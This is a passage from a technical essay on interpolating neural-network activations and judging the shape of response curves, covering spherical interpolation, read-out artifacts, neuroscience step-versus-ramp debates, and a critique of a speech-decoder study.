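Let A and B both have length r, with an angle θ between them. Their dot product is r² cos θ, so the squared length of the mixture is r²D(α), where

D(α) = (1 − α)² + α² + 2α(1 − α) cos θ.

Halfway, D = (1 + cos θ)/2 = cos²(θ/2), and the midpoint has length r cos(θ/2). The two lagging waves shrank by the same factor, cos(θ/2).

To find the direction, draw A along the horizontal axis. The mixture then has the coordinates r[(1 − α) + α cos θ] and rα sin θ. If φ is the angle by which it has turned away from A,

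tan φ = α sin θ / [(1 − α) + α cos θ], and differentiating gives dφ/dα = sin θ / D(α).

D is 1 at both ends and smallest in the middle, so the direction turns slowest near the endpoints and fastest halfway.

| Angle θ | Length at the midpoint | Turning rate at the ends (radians per unit of α) | Turning rate at the midpoint | Share of the turn completed at α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.97r | 0.50 | 0.54 | 25% |
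| 60° | 0.87r | 0.87 | 1.15 | 23% |
| 90° | 0.71r | 1.00 | 2.00 | 20% |
| 120° | 0.50r | 0.87 | 3.46 | 16% |
| 150° | 0.26r | 0.50 | 7.46 | 9% |

The uneven turning matters because transformers normalize activations before using them. *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) shows that RMSNorm, a common method, projects the activation straight onto a sphere, which keeps only its direction, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. LayerNorm, an older method, does the same after subtracting the average of the coordinates.

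If a network normalizes the mixture and then measures linearly how far it lies along the direction from A to B, the read-out, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is ½ + (α − ½)/√D(α). With endpoints at 90 degrees, it is 0, 0.18, 0.50, 0.82 and 1 at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. These values form a mild S-shape even though the network does nothing to sort its inputs into categories. At 150 degrees, the value at α = 0.25 is only 0.04, and the curve could be mistaken for a step. It therefore makes sense to measure the angle θ between the endpoints of each pair before interpreting the response curve, and to compare the curve with this formula as well as with a straight line.

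The loss of length also makes a layer's contribution larger relative to the residual stream. The layer computes its contribution from the normalized activation, so the contribution does not shrink when the mixture does. At the midpoint of a 90-degree path, a contribution of the usual size is 1.41 times as large relative to the stream as it would be at either end.

These formulas assume that A and B are equally long. Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, support this for the last position in four language models, where the standard deviation of the lengths within a layer was 2.5 to 7.3 percent of the average. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, also found fairly uniform lengths in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen models, but much more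 variation in Gemma.

The table shows that how far a straight path leaves the sphere depends on the angle θ. Janiak and colleagues expect most straight paths to stay close to the sphere because the activation space has so many dimensions, but many dimensions can also push paths further from it, since random vectors in such a space are nearly perpendicular. *Sampling Generative Networks* (2016) describes this effect in image generators, where random input vectors had lengths close to 10 but the midpoint between two of them had a length of about 7, more than four standard deviations below the expected value. Real activations are not random, however. Heimersheim and Mendel mention that the average activation in GPT-2 is not zero, and a shared component of this kind brings any two activations closer in direction. Finding out how far a given path leaves the sphere therefore requires measuring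 θ.

### Spherical interpolation

Spherical linear interpolation, or slerp, follows the arc between A and B instead of the straight line:

slerp(α) = [sin((1 − α)θ) / sin θ] A + [sin(αθ) / sin θ] B.

*Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) includes a proof that slerp between two vectors A and B of length 1 gives a vector of length 1 at an angle of exactly αθ from A, where θ is the angle between A and B. For example, with A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and α = 0.25, the straight mixture is (0.75, 0.25), which has length 0.79 and is 18.4 degrees from A. Slerp gives (0.92, 0.38), which has length 1 and is 22.5 degrees from A, a quarter of the 90 degrees between A and B.

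The case for slerp depends on whether an activation's direction matters more than its length. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this in seven language models by training probes, simple classifiers that predict a property such as sentiment or toxicity from an activation. Probes did about as well on normalized activations as on the originals, while probes given only the length did little better than chance. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) likewise reports that an image decoder was more sensitive to direction than to length.

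The length of activations still affects how well a model works. When Aparin and Gaintseva steered activations strongly towards a concept, making them 20 percent longer than the originals disturbed the model's predictions of ordinary text less than keeping their length fixed. Constant length therefore does not always disturb a model least. The finding also suggests that a straight path may disrupt a model for reasons unrelated to the two conditions, because it shortens activations by 29 percent at the midpoint when θ is 90 degrees.

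Slerp can overshoot when A and B differ in length. With lengths of 1 and 2 and an angle of 150 degrees, it gives a vector of length 2.7 at α = 0.75, longer than either endpoint. *Addressing degeneracies in latent interpolation for diffusion models* (2025) describes such overshoots and a method that sets the length of each mixture to (1 − α)|A| + α|B|. Rescaling a straight mixture this way corrects its length, but its direction still changes unevenly with α. To correct both, one can scale A and B to length 1, apply slerp to get the direction, and then set the length. If A and B point in exactly opposite directions, there is no single shortest arc between them. If they are almost parallel, slerp divides by a number close to zero, and a straight line works just as well.

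A straight path is better when the question concerns adding vectors, as in steering, or when no normalization follows the site. It also keeps α equal to the share of B in the mixture. Slerp is better when normalization follows and the angle is large, because it removes a bend that the straight path would introduce. Running both takes little extra work, and if a step is just as sharp on the slerp arc, uneven turning did not cause it. Heimersheim and Mendel used both kinds of path to move GPT-2's activations towards other real activations and in random directions. On both, the output changed sooner towards real activations, although Heimersheim later had doubts about the random baseline.

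### Two-dimensional slices

A line between two activations can miss a third region lying just beside it. Janiak and colleagues therefore also mapped flat slices through three recorded activations, A, B and C, using the formula

X = A + α(B − A) + β(C − P),

where P is the point closest to C on the line through A and B. If A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0) and C = (1, 3), then P = (1, 0), and C lies at α = 0.25 and β = 1. Subtracting P makes the two axes perpendicular. A step of 1 covers a different distance on each axis, though, so a plot with equal units for α and β is stretched unless |B − A| and |C − P| happen to be equal. Janiak and colleagues let both coefficients run from −0.25 to 1.25, which includes some of the space outside the triangle.

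They ran each point X three times, once in each prompt's context, and measured how far the output was from that prompt's normal output. They divided each of the three distances by its maximum over the slice and converted them into amounts of red, green and blue, so that a smaller distance gave more color. A patch of solid color is an area where the output stays nearly the same, and a sharp change of color is a boundary. A grid of 50 by 50 points needs 7,500 runs, compared with 50 for a single line. The middle of a slice is farther from the sphere than the middle of a line. With three perpendicular activations of equal length, the center of the triangle has 58 percent of that length.

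Slices suit experiments with three conditions. Maghsoudi and Mishra's "tri-modal" interpolation uses only two of the three speech modes at a time. In a slice where A is imagined speech, B is spoken and C is mimed, the length of C − P is the distance from mimed speech to the straight line between the other two. This distance would be near zero if mimed speech were simply halfway between them.

### Mixing one component and holding the rest fixed

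An experiment can interpolate only part of the activation. If S is a projection onto one component, then A + αS(B − A) moves that component towards B and leaves the rest at A.

The component may be a group of neurons. Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta copied the activations of chosen neurons from one speech mode into another at every time step and left the other neurons unchanged. Copying a single neuron changed the correlation with the true sound by only about 0.0001 on average. As they copied larger groups into mimed or imagined speech, the correlation first rose and then fell. They always replaced the chosen neurons' activations completely, which corresponds to α = 1.

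Bell chose as his component the 128 directions in the middle layer of Mistral-7B, a language model, in which a small nudge changes the model's prediction error most. He then took 25 pairs of unrelated prompts, A and B, and replaced either these directions or everything else in A's activation with the values from B. The table gives the median Kullback–Leibler divergence and how often the model's top choice for the next token matched its top choice for each prompt. The divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

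| Taken from B | Divergence from A's prediction | Divergence from B's prediction | Same top token as A | Same top token as B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 | 10.4 | 100% | 8% |
| The 128 sensitive directions | 0.03 | 10.4 | 96% | 8% |
| Everything else | 5.91 | 0.59 | 12% | 52% |

Replacing the sensitive directions barely changed the prediction, while replacing the rest moved it most of the way to B's. Bell concludes that a model does not store the content of its prediction in the directions where it is most sensitive to small changes. The remaining gap to B's prediction may come from the sensitive directions, which were still A's, or from the earlier positions, which still held A's text. Replacing the whole activation at the last position would distinguish these explanations.

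The two replacements also differ greatly in size. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions. If the difference between two prompts is spread evenly over them, 128 directions hold √(128/4,096), or about 18 percent, of its length, and the remaining directions hold 98 percent. A random set of 128 directions would make a fairer comparison. The choice of sensitive directions is also uncertain, because Bell estimated them from 200 prompts and different halves of the sample gave different sets. His formula allows any mixing coefficient, but he reports only the values 0 and 1, so the experiment identifies the component that moves the prediction but does not show whether the prediction moves gradually or in a jump.

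## Measuring the change and judging its shape

The shape of a response curve depends on the network, what the experimenter measures, how many values of α they use, and how they combine results from different pairs of inputs.

### What each read-out leaves out

A task score measures how good the output is, such as the correlation between a speech decoder's spectrogram and the true one. The score compares the output with a target, not with the outputs for A and B, so the output can change greatly while the score stays the same. Correlation also doesn't depend on overall scale, so doubling every number in the decoded spectrogram leaves it unchanged.

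The probability of a particular answer is easy to interpret, but it can't go below 0 or above 100 percent, which compresses changes near the ends. A rise from 99 to 99.99 percent is almost invisible on a plot, even though it takes about the same change in the model's raw scores as a rise from 50 to 99 percent.

The logit difference, which is the raw score for answer B minus the raw score for answer A, avoids this compression. It equals the log-odds, ln(p_B / p_A). But if the mixture makes the model prefer a third answer, the scores for A and B can fall by the same amount and leave the difference unchanged.

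Janiak and colleagues plotted the difference between the logits of the two prompts' top predictions for each of their three dissimilar pairs of prompts. This difference changed in much the same way as the distance between final activations, so the jump they found did not come from converting logits into probabilities.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence takes every possible answer into account. If p are the probabilities in the ordinary run and q those in the run with the mixture, the divergence is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all answers. It does not show which answers became more likely. Its curve also always starts flat, because for small changes the divergence grows with the square of the change. Suppose a model has two possible answers and their logit difference rises steadily from −2 to 2. At α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the KL divergence from the starting point is only 4, 22 and 54 percent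 of its final value. The beginning of this curve could be mistaken for a plateau, but the curve has no matching plateau at the other end.

Comparing real activations with random ones can separate this built-in flatness from a true plateau. The flatness affects both, so it can't explain why Heimersheim and Mendel found a long plateau only around real activations. They also measured the distance and angle between activations in a late layer.

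Measuring distances between later activations doesn't require choosing any answers. The distance d(α) is how far the later activation has moved from its value in A's ordinary run. Dividing by d(1) makes every curve end at 1. If the later activation moves steadily in a straight line, d(α)/d(1) equals α. If it moves steadily along a semicircle, the values at α = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 are 0.38, 0.71 and 0.92. The flattening towards the end could again be mistaken for a plateau.

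The relative distance uses both endpoints:

r = |x − x_A| / (|x − x_A| + |x − x_B|),

where x is the later activation for the mixture, and x_A and x_B are the later activations at α = 0 and α = 1. It also equals α for steady movement in a straight line, and on the semicircle it stays closer to α, at 0.29, 0.50 and 0.71. Its weakness is that any activation equally far from both endpoints gives 0.5. With endpoints 10 units apart, r is 0.5 for an activation 5 units from each, which is exactly halfway, and also for one 50 units from each, which resembles neither. Plotting the two distances separately distinguishes these cases.

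### A steep probability curve from a steady change

Suppose a model chooses between two answers and its logit difference, z, rises linearly from −10 at α = 0 to 10 at α = 1. The probability of the second answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which reaches 10 percent at z = −2.2 and 90 percent at z = 2.2. These points are 4.4 apart in a total range of 20, so the probability rises from 10 to 90 percent within 22 percent of the path.

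If the logit difference rises from −2 to 2 instead, the probability only goes from 12 to 88 percent over the whole path, and the curve is nearly straight. In both cases the logit difference changes at a constant rate, and the two models differ only in how confident they are at the endpoints. For a total change of R in the logit difference, centered on zero, the 10–90 percent transition takes up 4.4/R of the path if R is more than 4.4. A steep probability curve therefore does not show that the representation is categorical, because the model may just have been very confident at both endpoints.

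In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) studied this relationship in real language models. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct yes-or-no questions about whether it would make certain statements, some typical of a psychopath or a narcissist. They computed a steering vector, the difference between the average activations for two contrasting sets of examples, and added m times this vector at one layer. For m between 0 and 1, this resembles the interpolation formula A + α(B − A), with the steering vector in place of B − A.

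As m increased, the probability of an answer that fit the persona followed an S-shaped curve. Bigelow and colleagues modeled the log-odds as

am + b + γNᵏ,

where N is the number of example answers in the prompt, k is less than 1, and a, b and γ are constants. The log-odds therefore change linearly with steering strength. The model's predictions for strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities across five personas. Bigelow and colleagues describe the resulting shifts in behavior as sudden, even though their own formula contains no sudden change in the log-odds.

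The straight line holds only over a limited range. The S-shaped curve held for m from −3 to 3 for three personas and from −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. Much stronger steering brought the probability back towards 50 percent, which is chance for a yes-or-no question, even when the prompt contained many examples.

Recording only the top-scoring token hides any gradual change. If the logit difference rises from −10 to 10, the first answer is on top until α = 0.5 and the second answer is on top afterward. The same happens if it rises from −2 to 2, or even from −0.01 to 0.01, where the second answer's probability only goes from 49.75 to 50.25 percent. Any gradual change in which the top answer switches therefore looks like a flip. The flip also appears in text generated by always taking the top token, and one different token can change everything that follows. An abrupt difference between two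 completions is therefore weak evidence of an abrupt change inside the model.

### Three summaries of the shape

Comparing many curves requires numbers. The three most useful ones apply to a curve rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

- The maximum slope is the largest change in the read-out per unit of α.
- The 10–90 percent width is the share of the path over which the read-out goes from 0.1 to 0.9.
- The plateau length is the share of the path before the read-out has moved a chosen amount from its starting value, here 0.1. The same measurement from the other end gives the second plateau.

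| Read-out | Maximum slope | 10–90 percent width | Plateau at each end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, for either range | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Probability, logit difference from −2 to 2 | 1.3 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| Probability, logit difference from −10 to 10 | 5.0 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

By this definition even a straight line has a "plateau" of 0.10 at each end, so only the excess over 0.10 is informative.

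More than one of these numbers is worth reporting. A curve that jumps from 0 to 0.5 at α = 0.25 and from 0.5 to 1 at α = 0.75 has a width of 0.5, which suggests a fairly gradual change, but its maximum slope is very high. Only the plot shows that the curve has two steps. The width is also ambiguous for a curve that rises, falls and rises again, crossing 0.1 or 0.9 more than once.

Plateau lengths based on a fixed amount of change can be misleading when some pairs of endpoints differ more than others. Heimersheim and Mendel measured how far they could move an activation before the KL divergence exceeded 0.5. In the two-answer example, a logit difference rising from −10 to 10 reaches this threshold at α = 0.48, and one rising from −2 to 2 reaches it at α = 0.60. The second curve is much closer to a straight line, yet its plateau is longer because its endpoints are more alike. A fixed threshold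 is suitable for measuring how large a disturbance a model tolerates, but a threshold for judging shape should be a share of the total change.

### How many values of α to test

With n evenly spaced values of α, neighboring values are 1/(n − 1) apart. If the read-out stays between 0 and 1, it can't rise by more than 1 from one value to the next, so the highest observable slope is n − 1. This limit is 4 for the five values Maghsoudi and Mishra used, and 49 for the 50 values Janiak and colleagues used. With five values joined by straight lines, even an instantaneous jump normally has a measured 10–90 percent width of 0.2, only slightly narrower than the 0.22 in the threshold example.

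The measured slope also depends on where the boundary falls relative to the tested values. The steep probability curve above has a true maximum slope of 5. With five values of α, its measured slope is about 2.0 if the boundary is at 0.5, which is one of the tested values, and about 3.4 if the boundary is at 0.625, midway between two of them. With fifty values, the measured slope of the original curve is almost exactly 5.

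An efficient approach is to start with a few values and then repeatedly halve the interval where the read-out changes most. If there is a single boundary, eight extra runs narrow an interval of 0.25 to about 0.001, a spacing that would take about a thousand runs on an even grid. Halving also helps to distinguish a steep slope from a true jump, because the measured slope across a jump doubles with each halving, while that of a steep but continuous curve stops rising once the spacing is fine enough.

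A finer grid makes the maximum slope more sensitive to noise. Some read-outs are noisy even when the network is deterministic, such as a probability estimated by sampling answers. Even with 2,500 samples per value of α, an estimate near 0.5 has a typical error of 0.01. With errors of this size at 50 values of α, a straight line with a slope of 1 would typically appear to have a maximum slope of about 2.5. These errors affect the 10–90 percent width much less.

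### Combining the curves from many pairs

Abrupt switches that occur at different points can average out to a gradual ramp, as in the place-cell model of Solstad and colleagues. In the extreme case, where every pair of inputs switches instantaneously and the switch points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean curve is a straight line.

The median curve for the same pairs stays at 0 until half the pairs have switched, then jumps to 1. In this case the jump correctly reflects the sharp switches of individual pairs, but the curve doesn't show how widely the switch points are scattered. The median can also miss a large minority of pairs that behave differently. If 60 of 100 pairs jump at the midpoint and the other 40 change along a straight line, the median is still a single step at the midpoint.

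Janiak and colleagues plotted median curves for 1,000 pairs of prompts and noted that these could become sharper during training just because the jumps moved closer together. They also calculated the maximum slope of each curve before taking the median, which avoids this problem because moving a jump along the path doesn't change its slope. However, if all the curves have the same shape and differ only in position, scatter blurs the mean curve but not the median, which is the curve with the middle position.

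The S-shaped curves of Bigelow and colleagues have the same ambiguity. They averaged results over 100 random prompts for each combination of steering strength and number of examples, then fitted their formula to the averages. They note that the formula fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. If each prompt switched abruptly at its own steering strength, and those strengths followed a bell-shaped logistic distribution, the average would be exactly the S-shaped curve their formula predicts. Their results therefore show that average log-odds change steadily, but don't establish that the log-odds for each prompt do.

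The remedy is to plot the individual curves, or a random sample if there are thousands, and to show the distribution of slopes and switching points. One can also align the curves at the point where each crosses 0.5 before averaging them. The average then preserves the shape of both sharp switches and straight lines, provided the curves are not noisy.

### Steps and ramps in single neurons

Neuroscientists have argued over this problem for more than a decade in studies of the lateral intraparietal area, a part of the monkey brain involved in planning eye movements. Their dispute shows how much the answer can depend on the analysis. While a monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving, the average firing rate of many neurons in this area gradually rises or falls. Many researchers interpreted this change as a running total of the evidence.

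In *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making* (2015), Latimer, Yates and colleagues pointed out that the ramp might exist only in the average. If a neuron's firing rate jumps once per trial, at a different time each trial, the average across trials still rises smoothly. They fit two models to the individual trials of 40 neurons. In the ramp model, the rate drifted noisily until it reached an upper limit. In the step model, it jumped once to a higher or lower level. The step model fit better for 31 of the 40 neurons.

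The first objection, raised by Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues (2016) in their *Comment* on that paper, was that the ramp model assumed a fixed start while the step model allowed for variable timing. They estimated that the monkey used only about 70 to 300 milliseconds of evidence in trials lasting 500 to 1,000, so a short ramp could begin at various times. They also cited experiments in which evidence arrived in separate pieces and the neurons' firing changed by a graded amount with each piece.

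Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016), in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, found another problem. When the evidence pointed away from a neuron's preferred choice, the firing rate in the ramp model drifted down to almost zero, while real neurons leveled off at around 10 spikes per second. To test whether this mattered, they simulated ramping neurons and ran the original analysis on the simulated data. It correctly favored the ramp model in 31 of 32 data sets. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the same kind of simulation, the analysis strongly favored the step model, even though the simulated neurons still ramped.

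Latimer, Huk and Pillow (2017), in *No cause for pause*, then added a minimum firing rate to the ramp model, and each model was the better fit for about half the neurons. The stepping model still performed better when they used only the early part of each trial. A later paper, *Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, relaxed the models' assumptions about the randomness of spikes and again found that stepping fit more neurons than ramping did. Similar analyses of other signals have been just as inconclusive. In *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements*, about half of the individual trials looked like steps and half like ramps.

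Recording many neurons at once reduces the need to average over trials. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) recorded up to 203 neurons simultaneously in the same brain area. The neurons' combined activity wandered up and down within a single trial, as the gradual account predicts. This is strong evidence that the population's activity changes gradually, but Latimer and colleagues had noted that a population could ramp even if its neurons stepped at different times.

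*Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* (Luo, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that activity in the frontal cortex and striatum of rats changed gradually as evidence accumulated, then shifted rapidly when the animal seemed to commit to a choice. The moment of commitment varied between trials, which could explain why average activity followed a smooth curve. The responses of individual neurons ranged from ramps to steps, with many in between.

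An interpolation test avoids much of this difficulty, because researchers can read a network's activations directly and repeat a run at any α. Fitting only two templates is still risky, however. In *Linear and categorical coding units in the mouse gustatory cortex*, Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) let mice taste eight mixtures of sugar and salt water and fitted both a line and a step to each neuron's average firing. They labeled each neuron by the fit with the larger F statistic (the variation a fit explains relative to the variation it leaves unexplained, adjusted for the number of parameters), or "other" if neither fit was significant. Linear responses were more common just after tasting, and steps that matched the animal's choice became more common just before it responded.

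The "other" label keeps the procedure from forcing every curve into one of two classes, but the procedure can still label smooth S-shaped curves as steps. In the threshold example, the logit difference rises steadily from −10 to 10. For the resulting probability curve, sampled at the same eight mixing proportions, the F statistic is about 36 for the step and 20 for the line, so the procedure would label it a step. Adding an S-shaped template with an adjustable slope would avoid this. It also helps to test any classification procedure on simulated curves of known shape, including hard-to-classify ones, before trusting its labels.

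### Controls

An untrained network with the same architecture but random weights shows how much of the curve comes from the architecture alone. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in untrained language models and increasingly sharp ones as training progressed, so the models learned the jump. However, the angle between the endpoints may differ between the two networks, and a larger angle bends the curve more wherever normalization follows, so the angle should be measured in both.

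Interpolating between two inputs from the same condition tests whether a step is related to the difference between conditions. If the path between two spoken sentences is as abrupt as the path from a spoken sentence to an imagined one, the step does not mark the boundary between spoken and imagined speech. Janiak and colleagues found nearly straight curves in a small model for similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust". Reporting d(1) for such pairs is important because dividing by it magnifies small irregularities when the endpoints produce almost the same output.

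Random activations show whether the network would respond the same way to any path of that length. The simplest kind varies equally in all directions, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel therefore drew random activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones. The covariance describes how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. GPT-2 was much less sensitive to the simplest kind than to the kind matched to real activations, so a comparison with the simplest kind would have made GPT-2 seem unusually sensitive to almost any real direction.

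Random activations drawn from a normal distribution can differ from real ones even when the mean and covariance match. A normal distribution forms one cloud, whereas real activations may form several clusters with gaps between them. Estimating the covariance also takes a lot of data. With 1,000 recordings of a 4,096-dimensional activation, the estimate allows variation in at most 999 dimensions, so the random activations don't vary in the rest.

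Repeated recordings, such as the two spoken versions of each sentence in VocalMind, show how much of the difference between A and B is due to chance. A language model normally gives identical activations for identical prompts, so paraphrases can replace repeats. To calculate a margin of error, one should resample whole pairs of inputs, or whole sentences if several pairs share one. The values along a single curve are not independent, so treating them as separate observations makes the result look far more certain than it is.

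### From the curve to a conclusion

The order of the checks matters, because some results make the later ones pointless.

1. **Is there a change to describe?** The run at α = 0 must match the ordinary run, and the endpoints must differ by more than repeated recordings do. Otherwise the shape of the curve has no meaning.
2. **Could the site reveal a step?** If the output at α = 0.5 is exactly the average of the endpoint outputs for every pair, everything after the site is linear. The test needs an earlier site.
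3. **Is the grid fine enough?** Add values around the boundary until the maximum slope stops rising or keeps doubling. With only a few values, one can say which interval contains most of the change, but not how abrupt it is.
4. **Do individual pairs have the same shape as the pooled curve?** If they differ, report how many pairs show a step and how many a ramp.
5. **Does the step appear in every read-out?** If the probability or the top token switches while the logit difference and the later activations change steadily, the representation is graded and the threshold is in the output.
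6. **Do the controls show the same step?** If the untrained network does, or if normalization alone predicts it, the step is not evidence of learned categories. If it appears equally in pairs from one condition or between matched random activations, the network may have boundaries, but there is no evidence that they separate these two conditions.

If a step passes all six checks, we can conclude that the layers after the site switch between two ways of responding along the tested path. Distances between activations in later layers can then help distinguish attracting clusters from a stretched continuum.

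If the curve is a ramp in individual pairs and on a fine grid of α values, and interpolating at this site could have revealed a step, we can conclude that the measured output changes roughly in proportion to α along that path. The layers before the site may still have stretched the difference between the conditions, and only running a series of intermediate inputs can test whether they did.

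## A gradual result examined: spoken, mimed and imagined speech in a brain-signal decoder

Maghsoudi and Mishra conclude that spoken, mimed and imagined speech lie on "a shared continuous causal manifold" in their decoder, with mimed speech in the middle. A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, so they are claiming that the decoder represents the three modes as points on a continuum. Their response curves are smooth, as expected if the claim is true. But the curves at one of their two sites would have been smooth whatever the decoder represented, and the scores at the ends of the curves are hard to reconcile with the decoder's normal performance.

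### The experiment

The dataset, *VocalMind* (2025), contains over an hour of recordings of single words and sentences. Maghsoudi and Mishra used only the sentences, with 200 recordings per mode. Maghsoudi, Chillale and Shamma studied the same sentences and list 110 electrodes.

The convolutional site is the output of the decoder's first layer, a convolution with 64 channels. The recurrent site is the output of the three-layer recurrent network, which processes the sentence forwards and backwards with 256 units for each direction. A linear layer turns the resulting 512 numbers into the spectrogram. At each site, Maghsoudi and Mishra mixed activations at α = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for every ordered pair of modes.

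They scored the output by its correlation with the sentence's true spectrogram and by its mel cepstral distortion, which measures error in the shape of the sound spectrum (lower is better). Mimed and imagined speech make no sound, so their "true" spectrogram has to come from the sentence spoken aloud.

Without any intervention, the decoder scored as follows. The middle column allows for differences in timing by warping the output to fit the target.

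| Mode | Correlation | Correlation after warping | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | 0.752 | 0.818 | 2.79 |
| Imagined | 0.725 | 0.833 | 2.88 |
| Mimed | 0.569 | 0.793 | 3.29 |

Spoken and imagined speech have nearly the same correlation. The standard deviation for imagined speech was 0.10, almost four times the difference between the two correlations, and warping reverses their order.

Replacing a whole layer's activations produced much larger differences:

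| Activations from | Put into the run for | Correlation | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken | Imagined | 0.954 | 1.63 |
| Spoken | Mimed | 0.954 | 1.63 |
| Mimed | Imagined | 0.534 | 3.31 |
| Imagined | Spoken | 0.177 | 3.70 |

With interpolation at the convolutional site, both scores changed almost linearly with α. The intermediate values were less stable at the recurrent site. Maghsoudi and Mishra describe the curves overall as smooth and monotonic, meaning they never reverse direction, and conclude that the decoder does not represent the modes as discrete categories.

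### The score of a blended output

Only a linear layer follows the recurrent site, so interpolating there always gives a weighted average of the two ordinary outputs, and those two outputs alone determine the shape of the correlation curve.

Let s_A and s_B be the standard deviations of the two outputs, ρ_A and ρ_B their correlations with the target, and c their correlation with each other. The covariance of the blend with the target is the blend of the two covariances:

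s_T[(1 − α)s_A ρ_A + αs_B ρ_B],

where s_T is the standard deviation of the target. The variance of the blend is

(1 − α)²s_A² + α²s_B² + 2α(1 − α)s_A s_B c.

Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations removes s_T and gives

ρ(α) = [(1 − α)s_A ρ_A + αs_B ρ_B] / √[(1 − α)²s_A² + α²s_B² + 2α(1 − α)s_A s_B c].

If the two outputs vary equally, the numerator is a straight line from ρ_A to ρ_B. The denominator is √D(α), the same factor by which straight-line interpolation shortens activations, with c in place of cos θ. This factor is less than 1 between the endpoints, so dividing by it makes the curve bow upward.

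The table shows three examples with equal standard deviations and assumed values of c. The first uses scores from the replacement runs, and the second uses scores from normal decoding. In the third, A is noise unrelated to the target or the spoken output.

| Path | c | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined to spoken, replacement scores | 0.2 | 0.177 | 0.444 | 0.730 | 0.908 | 0.954 |
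| Imagined to spoken, normal scores | 0.6 | 0.725 | 0.794 | 0.826 | 0.808 | 0.752 |
| Noise to spoken | 0 | 0.000 | 0.302 | 0.675 | 0.905 | 0.954 |

The first curve climbs smoothly no matter how the decoder represents the two modes. The second rises above both endpoints because averaging two imperfect reconstructions cancels some of their errors. When the reconstructions have equal standard deviations, mixing a little of A into B improves the score whenever ρ_A is greater than cρ_B. So the curve at this site can be non-monotonic even if the decoder does nothing unusual to the mixtures.

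The third curve is as smooth as the first, so the reasoning that puts imagined and spoken speech on a continuum would put noise on it too.

The formula also limits what "less stable" can mean. If both endpoints correlate positively with the target, the curve for a single recording can have one peak, but it can't dip below the lower endpoint. Poor alignment in time, which Maghsoudi and Mishra suspect, would lower c, and that raises the middle of the curve if the endpoint scores stay the same. A dip in an individual curve would therefore point to a coding error or to some randomness left on during the test. (The distortion score follows a different formula because it involves a logarithm, but it too is a smooth function of an output that moves in a straight line.)

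### Where the endpoint scores come from

The replacement score of 0.954 conflicts with the score of 0.752 for spoken activations in normal decoding. Maghsoudi and Mishra attribute the higher score to the decoder's internal representations, but those can't explain a difference between two runs with the same activations.

In the experiments on parts of a layer, they put imagined activations into one of four groups of convolutional channels during a spoken run, and the correlation was still between 0.932 and 0.940. If the spoken run's correlation had started at 0.752, adding imagined activations would have improved it by about 0.18, so it is much more likely to have started near 0.95.

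The recurrent site allows a more exact check. Maghsoudi and Mishra replaced activations there early, midway or late in the sentence. The linear layer handles each time step separately, so the replaced stretch produces the donor's output and the rest is unchanged. The endpoints are 0.954 for spoken and 0.177 for imagined speech. If each window covers a third of the sentence, a spoken run with one imagined third should score roughly ⅔ × 0.954 + ⅓ × 0.177 = 0.695. The reported scores are 0.698, 0.694 and 0.686. An imagined run with one spoken third should score about 0.436, and the reported scores are 0.450, 0.427 and 0.402. Averaging correlations this way is only an approximation, but a good one here. The three windows matter almost equally, so the results give little support to the "narrow temporal bottleneck" that the paper reports at this site.

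The endpoints in these runs were therefore about 0.95 and 0.18, and the decoder was probably not the one that scored 0.725 on imagined speech. Spoken activations also gave identical scores, 0.954 and 1.63, whether they replaced imagined or mimed ones. Both replacements probably used the same decoder, because two separately trained decoders are very unlikely to agree to three digits on both measures.

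The simplest explanation is that the replacement runs all used a decoder trained on spoken speech, which handled imagined signals badly because it had not been trained on them. A correlation of 0.954 would also make sense if the test included recordings from the decoder's training data. Both explanations are uncertain but easy to check with the original code.

Another conflict in the results suggests the same explanation. Copying activations from spoken runs into mimed or imagined runs eventually lowered the score as the group of copied neurons grew, yet copying every neuron gave the highest score. These results would be consistent if the neuron experiments used a decoder trained on the receiving mode and the whole-layer experiments did not. The September follow-up by Maghsoudi, Mishra and Dutta describes decoders trained on the receiving mode and tested on held-out recordings in six rounds,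 but it reports only changes in correlation and leaves out both interpolation and whole-layer scores.

This affects what the interpolation curves mean. If the decoder learned only from spoken speech, it was not trained to represent imagined speech, whether as graded or categorical. A path from imagined to spoken activations would then run from unfamiliar signals to familiar ones, and the rising score would show how well the decoder handles signals unlike its training data.

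### The convolutional site

The convolutional site is more informative because three recurrent layers follow it. Each layer contains gates, smooth threshold functions that control how much a unit changes at each time step, and these could turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. Recurrent layers also feed their state back into the next step, so they could pull a mixture towards one mode during a sentence, much as an attractor network would. A single score for the whole sentence would average over any such shift.

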